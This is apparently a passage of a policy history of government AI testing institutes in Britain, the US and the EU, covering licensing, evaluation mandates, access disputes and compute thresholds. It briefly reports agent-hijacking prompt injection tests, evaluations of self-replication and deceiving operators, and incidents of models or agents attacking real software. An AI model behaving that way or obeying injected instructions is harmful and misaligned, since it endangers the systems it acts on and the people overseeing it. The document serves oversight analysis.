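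DEF CON held a second exercise in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as less flashy and more procedural than the first, and as an attempt to simulate a realistic evaluation of a language model.

### Licences and audits in the Senate

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of models above some level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent experts would audit models against those standards.

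Altman's example of such a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. ARC had tried to measure much the same ability in GPT-4 but had only preliminary results, so Altman was proposing to base a legal condition on a kind of test that was still experimental. Nobody had worked out how good at self-replication a model could be before an agency should revoke its licence.

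Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Under her approach, the symptom chatbot would face strict rules because it gives medical advice. Altman's agency would focus more on the underlying model, however customers used it.

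OpenAI's written comment to NTIA was more cautious than Altman's testimony. According to Goodman, the company favoured voluntary commitments, such as pre-deployment testing, though it also considered requiring risk assessments for highly capable models. A company can consistently support voluntary tests now and licensing later, but only the tests could begin at once, because licensing needed an Act of Congress.

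### The observatory and the working group

The National AI Advisory Committee, a group of 26 experts that Congress set up to advise the president, also wanted the government to measure AI. Its first annual report was dated May and announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). The committee proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory, possibly at the National Science Foundation. MeriTalk reported that it would measure technical progress in AI, analyse its effects and costs around the world, and keep officials informed.

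The proposed observatory was the closest American counterpart to Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 monitoring plan. Clark was a member of the committee, so their plan may have influenced the proposal, but his membership does not establish who suggested it. Like the 2021 plan, the observatory was mainly a way to track the whole field. Officials could have learned from it that research on AI for hacking was growing quickly, but someone else would have had to test whether GPT-4 could hack.

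The committee also acknowledged how little capacity the government had. For most of its existence, the White House office that coordinated federal AI policy had the equivalent of three full-time staff, on loan, and it had lacked a director since August 2022. Congress had authorised more than $1 billion for AI work at several agencies in 2021 but had not provided all of it. NAIAC (2023) agreed with Anthropic that NIST was underfunded, and wanted it to have the money for testbeds for evaluating AI systems.

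Four members thought the report should have put people's rights first. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) asked for public-interest audits that involve affected people, with ways to remedy any harm the audits find. They also wanted more attention to police use of AI and to employers' use of algorithms to hire, monitor and dismiss low-paid workers.

Also on 22 June, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would set up a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Its volunteers would first help apply the AI Risk Management Framework to these systems and later support NIST's work on testing them. The group gave NIST more expertise without new funding from Congress, but volunteers with other jobs could not replace the permanent staff that Anthropic and the committee had asked for.

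### London's white paper and taskforce

Britain published its main policy document on regulating AI on 29 March. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new regulator and no new law for the time being. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. The government would create central functions to coordinate this work, one of which would assess risks across the economy.

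The central team would keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones, and identify risks that no regulator was covering. Suppose the symptom chatbot and a bank's debt adviser run on the same language model, and an update makes the model invent numbers. The medicines regulator might learn of wrong doses and the financial regulator of wrong repayments, without either knowing about the other's problem. A central team that received both reports could trace the errors to the model.

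However, the team would learn this only after the harm had begun, because the white paper gave it no laboratory and no power to demand a model before release. The government did mention one way to get information earlier: monitoring the compute used to train large language models, perhaps by requiring developers to report models above a certain size. It raised this as an idea for discussion and was wary of regulating foundation models too soon. That summer the Ada Lovelace Institute was still urging the government not to delay building up its monitoring.

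On 24 April the British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it compared to the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The money was in addition to the funding it had promised for computing after its compute review. The taskforce's first stated purpose was to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and encourage their wide adoption, with pilot projects in public services. The models were meant to be safe and reliable, but the taskforce was not yet mainly a testing body.

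At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was about $125 million, or eight times the increase Anthropic wanted for NIST. Altman had said that month that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the whole sum might have paid for one model like it. If a tester costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, the taskforce could employ 100 testers for more than six years with the same money.

### Sentinel

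In June the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, proposed that Britain create a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. The plan resembled the later AI safety institutes more closely than any other proposed in either capital that spring, because government scientists would examine the most capable models.

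Sentinel would work out which evaluations were useful, develop new ones and keep some of them secret from developers. Companies might begin by pledging to hand over their code and other details of their models. If enough countries joined, this could become a legal requirement, and developers might have to put their most capable models through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying them to member governments.

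The think tank thought an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none. For comparison, it gave the former budget of the AI company DeepMind, about £1 billion a year, ten times the taskforce's initial funding. It wanted a technical expert in charge, perhaps the head of a leading industry laboratory, with freedom from normal civil service rules. Sentinel would also need strong security, because a laboratory holding several companies' models would attract spies.

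Besides testing AI, Sentinel would design new kinds that people could understand and control more easily. It would also judge whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years and help to coordinate a slowdown. Within five years it was meant to become the "brain" of an international regulator. The think tank justified combining these roles by arguing that nobody yet understood AI well enough to write lasting rules, so regulators would have to do research as they went along.

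### Building, measuring and regulating

The plans of that spring combined three aims in different ways:

| Plan | Build models? | Measure them? | Regulate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's NIST memo | No | Yes, in a voluntary testbed | Not directly |
| DEF CON exercise | No | Yes, for two and a half days | No |
| Altman's Senate proposal | No | Yes, through independent audits | Yes, with licences |
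| US observatory | No | The field as a whole | No |
| British white paper | No | Risks across the economy | Yes, through existing regulators |
| British taskforce, as announced | Yes, or secure access to them | As part of making them safe | No |
| Sentinel | Yes, new and safer kinds | Yes | Eventually |

Combining building with measuring has advantages. Someone who has trained a large model knows where to look for its weaknesses, and a body that does ambitious research can recruit people who would not apply for a job running tests. But a body that builds a national model has a stake in its success. If Britain had spent most of £100 million on one model and the testers had then found that it gave dangerous medical advice, the same managers would have had to choose between publishing the result and protecting their investment. Building also costs so much that it can leave little or no money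 for other work.

Measuring and regulating are harder to separate, because a licence means little without a test behind it. The think tank's idea of Sentinel as a "brain" partly suggests a division of labour that would also have suited ARC, in which specialists run the tests and a public authority secures access and decides how to act on the results.

### Companies helping to design their own tests

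In both capitals, AI companies were helping to decide how their own models would be tested. Anthropic lobbied for a testbed it would use. Altman described the licence OpenAI would have to hold. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who led the design of the DEF CON challenges, said her group had worked "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society groups. Staff from Google and the AI company Cohere, both of which had supplied models, helped write the final report.

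Companies could use this influence to steer tests towards harms they already handle well, or to make the rules too expensive for competitors. A $2 million test would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but take 40 per cent of the funds of a start-up with $5 million. However, Altman told the senators that smaller developers should be exempt from the heaviest rules. Some commenters on NTIA's request objected to relying on audits at all. Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, three advocacy groups, warned that complex auditing schemes tend to strengthen the largest companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

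The counterargument is that governments could not have designed good tests without the companies. Only the developers had the models, and Anthropic told NTIA that people skilled in red teaming worked "almost exclusively" in private AI laboratories. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, went further in May, arguing that the industry should set the first limits itself. He said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", and the UK Government later quoted the remark in a progress report on its taskforce. The taskforce responded by hiring technical experts, including Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher from Oxford.

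Hiring is a good way to address the shortage of knowledge, which was less severe than Schmidt suggested. ARC and Stanford had developed tests outside the companies, NIST had decades of experience in running fair tests, and governments knew more about nuclear weapons than any AI company did. The companies' control of the models was a harder problem, because governments could not test a model without access to it, however much expertise they had.

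A government that needs a company's model can still choose the test questions itself. Developers supplied the software for NIST's face recognition test and understood it best, but NIST chose the photographs. Governments could have asked AI companies how to get the best performance from a model while deciding for themselves which dangers to test for, what result was unacceptable and what to publish.

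## What the 2023 institutes took up

On 2 November 2023, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The taskforce began in April as a plan to secure national AI models, but had since assembled a team to test models developed by others. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced an American institute inside NIST.

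### What Britain told its institute to do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and open voluntary channels for companies, universities and governments to exchange information.

The early evaluations would cover four subjects. "Dual-use capabilities" meant help with things like cybercrime and weapons, and "loss of control" meant abilities such as deceiving operators and self-replication. These two categories included most of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues had listed in May. "Societal impacts" included biased output and discrimination, which had long concerned the auditors. The institute would test "system safety and security" by attacking models' safeguards.

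The government also limited the institute's role. It would not be a regulator or decide whether a company could release a model. It would not declare any system safe, partly because evaluations may miss what a model can do. It also would not build national models, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since the testers would not be testing their own model. The taskforce's work on public-sector uses of AI and on Britain's own AI capabilities stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the institute belongs to the same department, so the ministers who oversee the testing also want people to adopt AI.

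The institute's access to models depended on a pledge by leading companies to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

### What the American institute was for

The Commerce Department wanted its institute to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the two institutes' joint work in a statement accompanying the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. She put safety standards first, followed by building the capability to test advanced models, sharing information and collaborating on research.

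According to the same press release, the British institute had a more urgent first task, which was to set up ways to test the powerful models expected in 2024 before their developers released them. Both governments wanted standards and tests, but the United States started with standards.

### Seven ideas and the evidence of influence

The best evidence that a proposal shaped an institute would be a founding document that cites it. If someone who wrote the proposal later helped run the institute, that is weaker evidence, because that person may have arrived after the main decisions. A resemblance between the proposal and the institute's work is the weakest evidence, because ChatGPT alarmed researchers and ministers at about the same time, and both could have independently thought of testing models before release.

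| Idea | Earlier proposals | Britain | United States | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house technical staff | Whittlestone and Clark; Ada Lovelace Institute | Research team inside a ministry | Small team inside NIST | Resemblance only |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Shevlane and colleagues | A priority from the start | Cyber, chemical and biological tests with other agencies | People moved |
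| Pre-deployment testing | Bommasani and colleagues; Shevlane and colleagues; Anthropic | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | People moved |
| Safety research | National Security Commission on AI; Tony Blair Institute | Broad, including safer kinds of AI | Mainly the science of measurement | Resemblance only |
| Information sharing | Brundage and colleagues; Mulani and Whittlestone | Voluntary channels | Confidential exchanges with developers and agencies | Resemblance only |
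| Shared tools | National Security Commission on AI; Whittlestone and Clark | Inspect, free testing software | Guidelines and test code | Resemblance only, though NIST already did this |
| Regular assessment of the field | Whittlestone and Clark; National AI Advisory Committee | Two recurring reports | Comparisons of American and Chinese models | Resemblance only |

No row in the table gets the top grade. The British institute's founding paper cites none of these proposals, though it names the Ada Lovelace Institute among several bodies whose work on societal impacts the new institute would build on. Officials named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, rather than any of these proposals, as the model for the international report on AI safety.

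The institutes' appointments are better evidence. Jade Leung was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the May 2023 paper on extreme risks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), she joined the British team in October 2023 and was its chief technology officer by May 2024. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper and had founded ARC, became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. So two people who had proposed dangerous capability evaluations were soon in charge of carrying them out. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, joined the British institute's advisory board and chaired the international report.

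Leung and Christiano could bring methods, contacts and a sense of which tests mattered. They probably did not persuade either government to start testing models. Britain had announced its taskforce before the paper came out, and Christiano was appointed five months after the American institute was created.

The evidence that Whittlestone and Clark influenced the institute is weaker than its resemblance to their 2021 plan suggests. At the institute's launch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed government capacity to "measure and monitor" AI models, which is close to the wording of the plan his colleague Clark had co-written. His remark is good evidence of how Anthropic saw the institute, but it doesn't show where ministers got the idea.

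### Why the two institutes inherited different traditions

The British department had a single AI researcher in June 2023, so the institute inherited few working habits and got its methods from the people it hired. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and its research leaders included Yarin Gal and Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher. They brought frontier evaluation with them, and their first concern with a new model was how much harm a determined person could do with it.

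The American institute became part of NIST, which had been testing AI since the late 1960s. NIST had learned to write procedures that gave the same result in two laboratories, to rely on volunteers, and to seek agreement from industry before recommending anything. Its AI consortium now includes more than 290 organisations. Its draft guidelines on automated evaluations cover whether a test is valid and whether others can repeat it, concerns already familiar to face recognition testers in 2017.

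Funding widened the difference between the American and British institutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That is two-thirds of the increase Anthropic wanted for NIST in 2023. A team with that budget can write guidelines and run some tests, but it would struggle to keep specialists in biology, hacking and AI behaviour ready for every new model.

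The American team still adopted a good deal of red teaming. NIST describes tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in, say, an email so that an AI agent reading the inbox will obey it. The team built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also wrote a program that searches for attacks, keeps improving the promising ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model, so that the results can be compared. NIST found that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look more secure than they are against an attacker who adapts.

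### What the British institute learned from its tests

Britain's institute ran evaluations on 16 models in its first year. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three methods: automated benchmarks, red teaming by experts on particular threats, and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, some people attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare the two groups' results.

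Uplift studies answer the question ministers care about most, but they need many participants. Suppose 12 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is:

- 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.145

The model may have more than doubled the success rate, but the result is still barely compatible with no effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin of error would halve to about 7 points and the effect would be clear. However, recruiting 400 novices could take so long that the developer releases another model first.

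The institute's first published results, from tests of publicly available models in April 2024, showed that even basic tricks defeated the models' safeguards. By then it had also tested at least one model before release, and by November it had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted this kind of pre-deployment testing, and Britain achieved it without passing a law.

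Outsiders could check only part of the institute's work. Ilott and Leung explain that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is a fair reason to withhold a method for making a pathogen, but withholding results also prevents the public from knowing whether the institute found something alarming and a company released the model anyway.

### The software and the two reports

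Inspect, the institute's testing software, may be its most durable achievement, because it doesn't depend on access to anyone's unreleased model. It does a similar job to EleutherAI's harness. The institute released it for free in May 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Other governments and some leading developers have adopted it. A developer and a government that both use Inspect can at least find out why their scores differ. As with HELM, developers could train on the published questions, so the institute also needs private tests.

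The regular assessment of the field became two publications. The institute has provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose interim version came out in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The British government asked the report's writers to summarise existing research and not to recommend policy. The report is therefore useful to a country with no laboratory of its own, but it is mostly limited to what has already been published.

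The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's own tests, so it is closer to what Whittlestone and Clark meant by monitoring. In another study, the institute compared the hacking abilities of models whose weights anyone can download with those of closed models. Through most of 2025 the downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind. Recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind. Repeating the measurement showed that the gap was narrowing, which a single test could not have done, and a minister can use that. For example, if a closed model learns to break into hospital networks in January, defenders may have until summer before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

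### New names and new remits

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This made the one strand of work for which the founding paper had credited the Ada Lovelace Institute much less of a priority. The renamed institute did not drop that work entirely, and has since published a large study of how AI persuades people. It has also grown to more than 100 technical staff.

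The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By March 2026 the centre's stated aims were to help the American economy adopt AI, promote American AI abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. Only the last two seem close to the institute's aims in 2023.

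The centre continued its testing. Agreements with frontier developers gave it access to models before and after release, and a waiver of the terms of service allowed its staff to try to break the models. Longpre and colleagues had wanted the same protection for independent researchers. The centre also led a taskforce of specialists from the National Security Agency, the energy department and other agencies. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements and updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

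Those agreements provide for confidential sharing of results with the developers. The centre's best-known public evaluations were of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model weights anyone can download. This is partly because the White House gave instructions to examine Chinese models. But it is also what one would expect when testers depend on developers' goodwill for access, since they can criticise DeepSeek without risking future access to models.

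### The American centre stops publishing

The public evaluations stopped in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. On 30 June Senator Budd's office released the *CAISI Letter* (2026), in which he asked the White House to let the centre publish again. Budd argued from national interest as much as from safety, and praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

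The White House completed the framework by its August deadline. It covers cybersecurity tests before release, and developers can decline to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). That limit has some logic, because a developer can still restrict a closed model after release. However, there is a strong reason to test downloadable models before release too, because nobody can recall published weights, and the British figures suggest that these models are only months behind.

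The White House has not released the framework, so outsiders can say little more about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted in September that it was still unreleased. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two. NIST used to publish the rules of its face recognition tests before anyone entered, but the rules here are secret, so nobody outside can judge what a good result would mean.

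The centre was still not publishing in November, three months after the White House finished the framework that was the stated reason for the pause. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Its director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026), and ABC News found in November that staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Supporters of the move hope it will bring influence and money, and critics fear political staff will soften findings to suit the industry, but neither side can cite an example because there are no published findings.

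### Who sees a model first

In September 2026, Anthropic left Britain's institute out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that the company had declined to submit the model. The news came five weeks after the institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. The timing doesn't prove anything about Anthropic's reasons, but a tester that depends on a developer's consent will always face doubts about whether publishing embarrassing findings affected its access.

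Two weeks later the American government was the obstacle. On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) cites a more specific reason from the same report, which is that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

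That reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in government software, officials will want to fix the flaws before more people, even allies, can use the model. But letting one government test first can easily prevent others from testing before launch at all. Suppose a developer finishes a model 20 working days before launch. If the American review takes 15 of them, the British testers have 5, too few to design new tests. If it takes all 20, they get the model on the same day as the public.

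On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The institute has also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which both appear in its simulated hacking study. Britain therefore kept the ability to measure these models but lost the chance to warn anybody before their release, which had been the institute's first task in 2023.

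The founding paper had treated access as a matter between the institute and the companies. Events in the autumn of 2026 showed that a third party could block that access. "Voluntary" is also not always a good description of what companies do for their own government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. A company that depends on Washington for contracts and export policy may find such a request hard to refuse. Britain has less to offer companies and less to threaten them with, and its plan to give the institute a legal footing, announced by November 2024, would not bind the White House.

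Relying on goodwill was still a sensible way to begin. It let a new institute examine 16 models in a year, while a law might have taken that long to draft and could have locked in the wrong tests. Occasional refusals matter little for learning how to test, but they matter much more for early warning, because the model that a developer or government most wants to withhold may be the one that most needs outside testing.

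Sharing results would reduce the damage. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their testing, and they carried out several joint exercises that year. If the American institute tested a model first and shared the full results, the British institute could accept testing second and concentrate on whatever the Americans had not tried.

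## What the institutes left out, and where it went

Britain and the United States set up their institutes without the power to demand a model, stop a release or make a developer report a training run. Neither government asked its institute to record the harm that AI products cause or to rank products for the public. Some of these ideas became law elsewhere, mostly in the EU, and one was American policy for less than 15 months.

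### Reporting large training runs

The American government adopted compute reporting in the same week that it announced its institute. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, directed the Commerce Department to make developers report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and the results of red teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Heim and Anderljung had recommended different thresholds for different fields a year earlier, but officials may not have got the idea from them.

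In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, proposed making this routine in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the proposed rule also covered fast-networked computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. At 40 per cent efficiency, such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days, so officials could have learned of the cluster before anyone used it for a reportable run.

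The rule was still a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can create a reporting duty by executive order without waiting for Congress, and the next president can remove it just as quickly.

The EU put its threshold into a statute, the AI Act. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is among the most capable, and classes it as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission can also add smaller models to the class on its own initiative. In its guidelines, the Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made such models.

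### A training run between the two thresholds

Suppose a company plans a language model with 300 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-3, training will take:

- 6 × 300 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations

The company rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that:

- 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ calculations a day
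- 3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.9 × 10²³ ≈ 52 days

The run passes the EU threshold on its fifteenth day. It would need about 145 days to reach the American threshold, so the company would have had nothing to report under Biden's order. GPT-4 also falls between the two thresholds, based on the outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, it can't wait until day 15, because a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If managers approve the plan on 1 March and training starts in April, the notice is due by 15 March. The company can argue in the notice that its model will be well behind the best ones and does not belong in the class. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it does not, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold,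 so a company that ignored them while waiting for an answer would already be in breach.

Better algorithms could quickly make both thresholds outdated. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast rate, which is below even the EU threshold. The Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes, but in July 2026 it was still 10²⁵.

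The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap for fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations in this example. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

### Compulsory evaluation in the EU

The AI Act makes evaluation compulsory but leaves most of it to the developer. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including red teaming, and reduce any risks they find. Providers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Shevlane and colleagues had asked developers to do much of this in May 2023. Like their paper, the Act sets no score at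 which a developer must stop.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

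The European Commission's access rules are much stronger than anything the British and American institutes have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, the machines that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own staff. ARC told NTIA in 2023 that auditors needed roughly this much access. The Commission can also make the company stop logging the tests, which helps keep the questions secret even on the company's own servers. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

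*Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate an AI model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when officials need to investigate a systemic risk. However, developers do not need to pass a government test before release.

The Commission also has few people to use these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts, but has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. That is a sensible precaution, though many people with experience testing unreleased models got it by working with developers.

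On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents some of those providers. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

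The EU had a reason to want better information. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. His remark appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duty to report serious incidents already existed by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

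The EU has delayed the part of the Act closest to what algorithm auditors wanted. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk uses of AI will now start in December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products in August 2028. People rejected by hiring software therefore have to wait for many of the Act's protections, although the EU can already demand the weights of a frontier model.

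### Laws in California and New York

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. A year later he signed a weaker one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

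Those developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must disclose in the summary how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than these companies spend on one training run.

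New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version agreed with legislators resembles California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws cover out-of-state companies that offer their models in the state, so the two states have revived part of the federal reporting duty. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the president has tried to discourage states from passing AI rules he opposes.

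Federal policy remains voluntary. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) replaced the compute threshold with a test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. In principle this is a better trigger than compute, since it measures the danger directly. The model in the example above could qualify despite its modest training run, but only if its developer volunteered it. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

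### What exists of the 2021 monitoring plan

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to keep watching the AI products that people already use. British and American institutions do some of this, but nobody has joined the pieces together:

| Part of the 2021 plan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Track new capabilities | The institute's trends report | The centre's public evaluations stopped in June 2026 |
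| Retest products for bias | Not a focus for the institute since 2025 | NIST's face recognition tests |
| Rank systems publicly | No regular ranking by the institute | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which opened with one model |
| Record harms | Left to regulators of particular sectors | Left to regulators of particular sectors |
| Count users | Questions in a national business survey | Questions in a national business survey |

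The last two rows show how partial this is. In 2021 the American road safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, but only for cars. A business survey can show that more clinics are using chatbots, but not whether the chatbots give good advice. To track harms across the whole economy, an official would have to fall back on something like the OECD's count of news reports.

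Proposals for public rankings have fared little better. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and they did not cover every frontier developer. Buyers therefore have less official information for comparing leading chatbots than buyers of face recognition software had in 2019.

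### Explanations for the omissions

Britain's institute began without legal powers because the government set it up too quickly to legislate first. The government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and had an institute by November, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from a draft AI law to enforcement against model providers. But speed doesn't explain well why the institute still has no legal powers in late 2026, when Britain has had three years to legislate. It also can't explain why the American institute did not collect reports on training runs, since Biden ordered those reports the same week the institute was announced.

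The lack of legislation describes the problem more than it explains it. Britain's ministers chose in 2023 not to propose a law, and by August 2025 they were still preparing to consult on one, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Congress never wrote Biden's reporting duty into law.

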